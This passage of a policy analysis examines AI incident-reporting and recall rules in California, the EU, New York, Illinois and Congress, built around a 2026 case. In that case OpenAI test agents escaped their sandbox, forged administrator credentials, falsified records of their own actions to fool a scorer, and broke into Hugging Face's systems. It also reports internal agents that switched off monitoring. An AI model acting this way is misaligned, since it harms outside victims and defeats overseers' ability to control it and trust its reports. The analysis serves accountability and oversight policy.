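Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Like carmakers' early-warning reports, the summaries are required even if no incident has happened. But an AI developer summarizes its own conclusions, while a carmaker has to count every claim and complaint.

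### Secrecy, penalties and whistleblowers

Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The emergency office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, the office must also publish an annual summary for the legislature and the governor, with the information anonymized and combined.

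Some secrecy is justified because a report might describe a weakness that attackers could still use. But the exemption has no end date, so a report stays confidential even after the developer has fixed the weakness. The annual summaries may contain little detail, because so few companies train models of this size that any specific description could identify the developer. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes individual crash reports every month with the company's name.

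A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. NHTSA can seek up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. SB 53 sets no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report.

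The same penalty applies to a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company manages risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

SB 53 also protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give monthly updates to the employee who made the report. Lawmakers removed contractors from these protections before passing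 the bill. Employees in other roles can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

### How the intrusion happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models worked as agents, meaning each copy pursued its own task over many steps. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They exchanged messages that OpenAI had not authorized, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems.

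OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

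The companies' own accounts supply most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of unauthorized internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to the test; they advise that it need not stop |
| July 5 | After agents cause an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
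| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that Hugging Face, in a later analysis, moved the start of the hacking from July 11 to July 9. The longer period probably includes preparation, because by July 9 OpenAI's agents had reached the internet but had not yet entered Hugging Face's production systems.

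Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion to the public on July 16, only three days after it locked out the remaining agents. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company wrote that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

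OpenAI also acted very quickly, disclosing its involvement two days after the July 19 alert. It might have found the connection without Hugging Face's notice, since its investigators discovered Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. But Hugging Face confirmed the link by recognizing the credentials and finding OpenAI's systems in its own records. By then the public knew about the attack, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole event quiet.

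### What OpenAI had noticed since May

OpenAI had evidence of a known failure about six weeks before the break-in. According to its technical report, an agent first tried to get around its internet restrictions on May 8. Agents were leaving notes for one another by May 13 and had reached the internet by May 26. An internal team noticed both behaviors at about that time.

The June 27 alert was a second warning. The staff who responded traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board, but advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. On July 5, after an outage that began late the previous day, incident responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests within two days.

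According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. This is plausible, even though on-call staff had described the board a week earlier, because the people who have the evidence are often not the ones who decide how to respond. Ford's recall office, for example, first voted on the Pinto without seeing the company's crash tests.

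On July 6 OpenAI promptly told JFrog, the maker of the internal service, about a flaw in its software that the agents had exploited. The security industry has an established routine for reporting flaws in another company's product, but OpenAI had no similar routine for reporting that its own models were escaping their restrictions.

OpenAI did not mention the May activity in its first public post, on July 21. It described the activity in August, at a security conference and in the technical report. OpenAI conceded in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote in the accompanying post that they "should have".

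SB 53's whistleblower rules would have given limited help to an employee who was worried in May. They would have protected a member of the team that saw the message board only if that person's job covered safety incidents and the person had reasonable cause to believe that the activity posed a catastrophic danger or broke the law. Unauthorized notes between agents would have been weak grounds for either belief before anyone outside OpenAI had suffered harm.

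### Applying the four categories

Three of SB 53's categories clearly do not fit. The categories for stolen weights and for loss of control both require a death or injury, and neither company reported one. The loss-of-control category is therefore ruled out even though OpenAI did lose control of its models.

The category for catastrophic risk comes closer to covering the intrusion. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition includes both kinds of conduct. But the harm was far too small. OpenAI found that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data, and neither company described damage anywhere near $1 billion in its account. The more natural reading of the law is that a catastrophic risk materializes only when the catastrophe happens, though a lawyer could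 argue that any harm counts once such a risk begins to materialize.

The deception category is the only one that might have applied. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 agent transcripts, about 7% of those they studied, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. Agents also forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal systems. Both acts can reasonably be called deceptive techniques, and forging the credentials defeated a control.

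OpenAI could point out that the falsified records the researchers found were small and obvious experiments, and that the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer rather than a person. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a correct answer if they had cheated to get it. But the statute's test is whether the model used deception "against the frontier developer". OpenAI ran the scorer, and a falsified record could mislead anyone at the company who relied on it.

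The incident would also have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. But OpenAI also found that a model could be more than a hundred times less prone to compromise infrastructure in this test when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. That finding is reassuring about the product but less so about future internal tests, where the same protections may be switched off. There was a reasonable case for reporting the incident under the deception category, but a company could easily have concluded otherwise if it wanted to.

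### How far the exclusion for evaluations reaches

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, similarly says the reporting duty covers only incidents outside an evaluation. The statute's exclusion is narrower than either account suggests.

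The exclusion appears only in the deception category. If a model under test caused a death through loss of control, the developer would have to report it whatever the test's purpose. For deception, the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's own controls or monitoring. A test that invites a model to lie to its monitors would qualify. This is sensible, because developers would run fewer such tests if they had to tell the state each time one elicited deception.

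The exclusion probably does not cover this event, because OpenAI's test had a different purpose. It measured whether a model could exploit a specific flaw in an assigned program, and the instructions told agents to use only that flaw. OpenAI could reply that any hacking test encourages a model to look for ways around security, but attacking an assigned target is different from forging credentials for the developer's own systems.

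### "Did not meet the threshold"

On August 10, a committee of the California State Assembly held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The likely reason is that it caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage, and three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require such harm.

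The deception category was harder to judge on that date because Wijk and colleagues did not publish their evidence of falsified records until August 26. Snow's testimony does not settle what the law means, because only the attorney general can sue for a penalty and a court would have to interpret the wording.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Confidentiality makes this hard for the public to check. If no reports appear, there may have been no qualifying incidents, or companies may not have reported them.

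Even if the intrusion had qualified, SB 53 would not have made OpenAI disclose it sooner. The 15-day deadline, counted from July 20, would have fallen on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. A duty to report the earlier warnings would have mattered more. Under the same deadline, a report on the observations in late May would have been due around June 10, a month before the break-in, and a report on the June 27 alert would have been due on July 12, when agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

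A report in June might have alerted the leaders who missed the message board in July, because someone at OpenAI would have had to describe the board in writing and decide whether it was dangerous. The report would not necessarily have stopped the attack, since the emergency office cannot order a developer to halt a test.

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents in which their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In September 2026, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German cases either.

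### Unreleased models and the meaning of a recall

The research model behind most of the attack had no customers, so OpenAI could stop using it without sending anyone a recall notice. In updates to its first post, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the model, and it also stopped work on models derived from it.

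GPT-5.6 Sol is a less straightforward case because customers were using it. The copies in the test ran without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and with other safeguards reduced, so OpenAI could fairly say that they did not represent its product. But the product ran on the same underlying model, and the safeguards were important in keeping it from behaving this way. If they had proved weak, OpenAI might have needed to restrict or update a widely used product.

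Hugging Face and its users most needed a warning, but they had not bought anything from OpenAI in connection with the test. A recall notice goes to a product's owners, which works well enough for cars. An AI prototype can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, whereas Ford's unsold prototype Pintos endangered no customers.

SB 53 partly allows for this by covering models from the start of training. But it does not let the state order a developer to withdraw a model, and it does not require a developer to notify the victim of an incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but SB 53 would not have penalized OpenAI for waiting.

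### The limits of the outside investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI, reviewed about 1,300 agent transcripts and spoke with nine of the company's researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. They valued that use at about $400,000.

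OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13. On July 29 the researchers and the company agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behavior.

The agreement excluded from review the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The researchers also did not study how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. They wrote that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

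These terms allowed a detailed account of the agents but left out what people at OpenAI knew and when. The period they covered began a month after a team noticed the message board and ended six days before the alert that exposed the attack. The dates included the June 27 decision to let the test continue, but none of the seven questions covered it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when remained "an open question". He praised the researchers' work but noted that it covered little of the company's organizational failures.

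The evidence about the agents is also limited. The researchers had too much material to read by hand, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, even though the same model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that these copies had made errors and could have misled them. They also had no access to the main research model, which OpenAI had shut down.

OpenAI deserves credit for letting outside researchers in while its own inquiry was still under way, since no law required it to. But a company that invites investigators can decide which questions they may ask. Valukas, whom GM hired, could at least examine what the company's engineers and lawyers had known about the ignition switch, whereas the researchers at OpenAI were not asked to examine what its staff had known. Members of Congress also demanded important records from OpenAI, with little success.

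### Whether a broader law would have covered it

A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, because OpenAI describes cheating as common in training and tests, and a rule covering every attempt by a model to get around a restriction could overwhelm a small state office with reports. But the Hugging Face attack was a clear case, and a rule limited to models that enter another organization's systems without permission would have covered it while leaving out most failed attempts.

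Governor Gavin Newsom's office answered critics by saying that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute requires the Department of Technology to conduct an annual review, starting by January 1, 2027, but only of the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. It does not require the department to reconsider what counts as a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to take that up separately.

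State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had first proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, have outside auditors review their safety practices every year, and maintain the ability to shut the models down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened an expert group to develop a new approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He signed the narrower bill a year after the veto.

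Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack because the bill had "multiple state pathways" that could trigger it. He had told KQED in July that SB 53 was strong. The two positions are compatible because SB 53 was the bill Newsom was willing to sign. Calvin and a former OpenAI employee also thought SB 1047 would have helped, mainly through its audits and by starting state oversight sooner.

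It is less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Agents broke into Hugging Face about six and a half weeks after the team first noticed the message board, and a yearly audit might easily have missed that period. But an earlier audit could have found a more basic weakness. OpenAI already used automated monitors to look for dangerous reasoning in many of its training runs, but had not applied them to this test. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

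OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they publicly called for a stronger SB 53. Some members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047 did not change their minds. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that federal regulation would be better and that he wanted a national institute to oversee the kind of training he blamed for the incident.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

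California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the attack and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of deceiving the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Neither accusation depends on whether the attack was a critical safety incident under SB 53.

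Bonta's lawsuit could therefore cost OpenAI much more than the $1 million penalty for failing to report. But it is also harder to win, because Bonta has to persuade a court that OpenAI's statements were deceptive or that its conduct endangered the public. A missed deadline would be easier to prove if the law had clearly set one.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified. It pointed to its published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. Other companies' disclosures support its first point, but they do not show that OpenAI handled its own warnings well.

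Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The agents' behavior fits SB 53's deception category better than the July attack does, because they were subverting the company's oversight directly and apparently outside any test designed to make them do so. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether their methods were deceptive and whether the behavior demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. If it filed a report, the law keeps that report confidential.

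The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). That claim will depend heavily on who at OpenAI understood the warnings of May and June, a question the outside researchers had agreed not to examine. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. If the case goes forward, the state can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over its internal messages from the weeks of the warnings.

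## Reporting and recall rules in the EU, New York, Illinois and Congress

SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for failing to report a critical safety incident, but it does not let the state take a dangerous model out of use. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to recall faulty systems in some circumstances and lets national authorities order a recall if a company refuses.

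The Act's definition of a recall suits software because it covers any measure meant to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. The provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is a business or public body that uses it. A provider that runs a system on its own servers could recall it by switching it off. Withdrawal is a separate measure that keeps a system from reaching customers who do not have it yet.

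Most of the Act's reporting and recall duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as screening job applicants, scoring people for credit or helping to run an electricity grid. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because millions of people use it, so these duties would probably not have covered the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

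### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces product rules) in the country where they happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to one of the harms in the table. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines, which depend on the harm.

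| Harm | Longest time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period runs from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, but the provider must report before the deadline if it has already established that the system caused the harm, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. It can send an incomplete report and finish it later, so it could not use GM's excuse for a long silence, that it was still looking for a complete explanation of the fault.

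A provider could still use the definition to delay reporting. An event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so a provider that denies the connection could argue that it never became aware of one. That argument would be weak if a robot had crushed a worker, but stronger if emergency-call software had given too low a priority to a patient who might have died anyway.

The category for fundamental rights has no equivalent in the American frontier-AI laws. If hiring software illegally rejected women, the provider would have to report it even though nobody was injured. But as Sidhu and colleagues note, the definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

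Deployers, such as banks and hospitals, must also immediately inform the provider and the authorities when they identify a serious incident. This gives regulators a second source of reports, which matters because deployers often see the harm first.

The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. For a model on the provider's own servers, this mostly means saving a copy of the faulty version before replacing it.

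### Correction, withdrawal and recall

Article 20 applies when a provider "considers or has reason to consider" that its high-risk system does not conform to the Act. The provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

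Because of the words "has reason to consider", Article 20 applies to a provider that should have known of a problem, even if it did not. American courts reached much the same rule for cars only in the 1980s, after years of litigation. But the problem must be a failure to meet the Act's requirements, and some of those are general. For instance, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a provider can dispute whether its system fell short, much as a carmaker can dispute whether a risk is unreasonable. Technical standards should eventually make some of these requirements testable.

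Article 79 lets a market surveillance authority act on its own. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk, it must evaluate the system, and the company has to cooperate. If it finds a breach, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and can give it no more than 15 working days to do so. If the company does not comply, the authority can prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system itself. Authorities in other countries and the European Commission then have three months to object.

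A system can meet every requirement and still be dangerous, like the Pinto, whose fuel tank met the federal standard of the time. Under Article 82, an authority that finds a compliant high-risk system dangerous can require the company to remove the risk.

A provider that breaches Article 20 of the EU AI Act faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. The Act does not list Article 73 among the duties that carry this fine, so each member state's rules determine the penalty for a late incident report.

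### Duties for the largest general-purpose models

Different rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

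Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, does. A company that signs the Code agrees to send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

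Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

The category for cybersecurity breaches fits the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face better than anything in SB 53 does. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, so a first report could have been due on July 25. OpenAI might have argued that no report was required, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. But some were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has promised to report cyberattacks involving its models, so it would have had trouble explaining why this one did not count.

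The Commission can also demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million. This is the closest thing to a recall power now in force over the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals. The Commission could not use its enforcement powers over these models until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the intrusion.

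*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the EU, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, reports on the largest models go to the AI Office, and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. If a bank's hiring tool and a hospital's scheduling tool failed because of the same flaw in their underlying model, two authorities might each receive half of the evidence, as two groups of specialists at GM did with the ignition switch.

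### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in 2026, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The duties for those systems now start well after the original date.

| Duties | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including incident reports | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
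| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice providers will begin reporting under it when the other high-risk duties apply. As of December 2026, the EU has incident rules in force for the largest models but almost none yet for the hiring, credit and medical systems that most directly affect individuals.

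### Evidence in European lawsuits

Richard Grimshaw's lawyers could get Ford's crash tests through American discovery, which requires each side in a lawsuit to hand over relevant documents. Most European courts give an injured person much less access to the other side's documents. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, narrows the difference.

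The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Both rules could greatly help people injured by AI, who can rarely show which part of a model went wrong. The directive also covers medically recognized psychological harm, which may help people who say a chatbot worsened a mental illness.

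This disclosure goes to a claimant after an injury, so it does not replace a report to a regulator, but it does make hiding a test result less attractive. However, a company may hesitate to call a fix a recall, because a court must take account of any recall when deciding whether a product was defective.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted laws modeled on California's. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois enacted its law on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

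New York and Illinois use California's thresholds for frontier models and large developers. They also copied its four categories of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The first version of New York's law used a different test, based on the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. If California's emergency office was right that the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify under SB 53, their laws would not have required a report either.

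The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it either determines that one has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours, but counts only from when the developer learns such facts. California allows 15 days from discovery. All three states also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

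The change in what starts the reporting clock matters more than the change in the number of hours. Under the old Part 573, a carmaker could avoid starting the clock by never deciding that it had a safety defect. In New York and Illinois, a developer can miss the deadline without having decided anything, if its staff already had facts that would have convinced a reasonable person that a critical safety incident had occurred. This improvement is limited in cases of deception, which require a judgment about whether the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A developer can reasonably argue about that for longer than 72 hours.

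New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Illinois's go to both the attorney general and the state emergency management agency. Sending reports to the attorney general can help enforcement because only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. In California, the attorney general may never see a report that the emergency office does not pass on. New York and Illinois also let the public report incidents, but officials do not have to review those reports.

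The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, it applies only to large developers. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the biggest companies the share is far smaller. Neither state lets an injured person sue under its act.

From 2028, Illinois also requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the part of the law on safety frameworks. These frameworks must cover how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The duty to report incidents is in another part of the law, so the auditor does not have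 to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have.

Illinois protects the same group of employees as California and lets them use the attorney general's existing workplace hotline. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. Illinois also encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

New York and Illinois both exempt the reports from public-records laws. New York's office must produce an annual summary of the incidents, anonymized and combined, from January 2028, and Illinois's agency must do the same from January 2029. The summaries must include any changes to the law that officials recommend. California's yearly review covers only which models and companies its law applies to.

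A developer could satisfy the New York and Illinois reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule, but none exists yet. New York would also require the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report. Illinois would accept the federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026 for regulating the most powerful AI models. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

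The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan's current text revises H.R. 9925, a bipartisan bill she introduced in July 2026 with Representative Jay Obernolte and others. The July bill would have set national standards for incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, and would have overridden new state laws on incident reporting. Trahan dropped the override of stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

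The Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft, did not require actual harm for a critical safety incident but left out models that deceive their developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state laws do almost the reverse, requiring harm in every category except deception. The draft might well have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI lost control of its agents even though they injured nobody. It would have missed a model caught disabling its own monitoring before it did anything else. A good definition would include both deception and loss of control, even when nobody is harmed.

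Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Under both MONITOR and FRONTIER, independent organizations would do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, which would help a company in Hugging Face's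 position. The government could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people overseeing the work.

Blocking a model's release is different from recalling a model that people already use. The July version of FRONTIER included a recall power, since it would have let the government suspend deployment. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders, while most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. A halting order could work like an emergency recall, but people who had relied on the model would not necessarily be told.

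Incident reporting is clearest in the July version of FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the December proposals concentrates on testing and approval and does not discuss reporting duties. A regulator that can test a model before release may find a fault before anyone is hurt, but testing cannot replace reporting. OpenAI's own tests missed the flattery in the April 2025 update, and a licensing system would also have to decide whether such a small update needed new approval. MONITOR's licensing requirement, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, applies to releases, so it would not by itself have covered the internal test from which OpenAI's agents escaped, though SAFE's testing of internal use might have covered it.

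The White House has not waited for Congress. Its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

### Adverse events, near misses and flaws

Researchers have proposed broader systems than any legislature has adopted. They differ mainly in what they would ask people to report.

The first is adverse-event reporting, an idea from medicine. An adverse event is harm that happens while someone is using a drug or device, whether or not the product caused it. A single report proves little, but a regulator that collects many can notice when one product appears too often. American makers of medical devices must report, normally within 30 days, any death or serious injury that their device may have contributed to. Patients and doctors can also send reports.

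*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, recommended a similar system for AI that would combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. SB 53 has both channels but accepts only reports of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most of the adverse events the group had in mind. An adverse-event system would have given officials one place to compare complaints such as the one a mother sent the Federal Trade Commission about ChatGPT in March 2025.

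Near-miss reporting starts before anyone is harmed. Dixon and Frase (2025), in a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, propose a mandatory system that counts near misses as AI incidents. As Sidhu and colleagues summarize the proposal, a standard report would cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organizations affected, and the context. Standard fields matter because broad categories can scatter related reports, as happened when NHTSA's codes let reports about one ignition switch be filed under engines, steering and headlights.

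Since 1976, American pilots have been able to confidentially report their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules, in return for some protection from penalties. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A near-miss rule could have required OpenAI to report the activity one of its teams saw in May 2026. But the team would have had to recognize it as a near miss, so the rule would have needed to list unauthorized internet access as an example.

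*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focuses on outsiders who find flaws. It defines a flaw as a condition or behavior that could lead a model to violate a safety policy or cause other undesirable effects, so people can report one before anything goes wrong. The paper proposes a standard form for flaw reports, programs at AI companies to receive them, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a central body to pass reports to every company affected. Software security already works much like this, as when OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its product.

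The central body is probably the most useful part, because models from different companies often share a weakness. A method that gets around one chatbot's safeguards may also work on several others. Today a researcher who finds such a method has to contact each company separately, and may break a company's terms of service just by testing its model.

Outsiders could find many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The incidents were mostly outages and similar faults, which are easier to notice than a dangerous conversation, so the share might differ for safety problems. The figure still suggests that a company's own monitoring misses many problems.

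### How broad a duty should be

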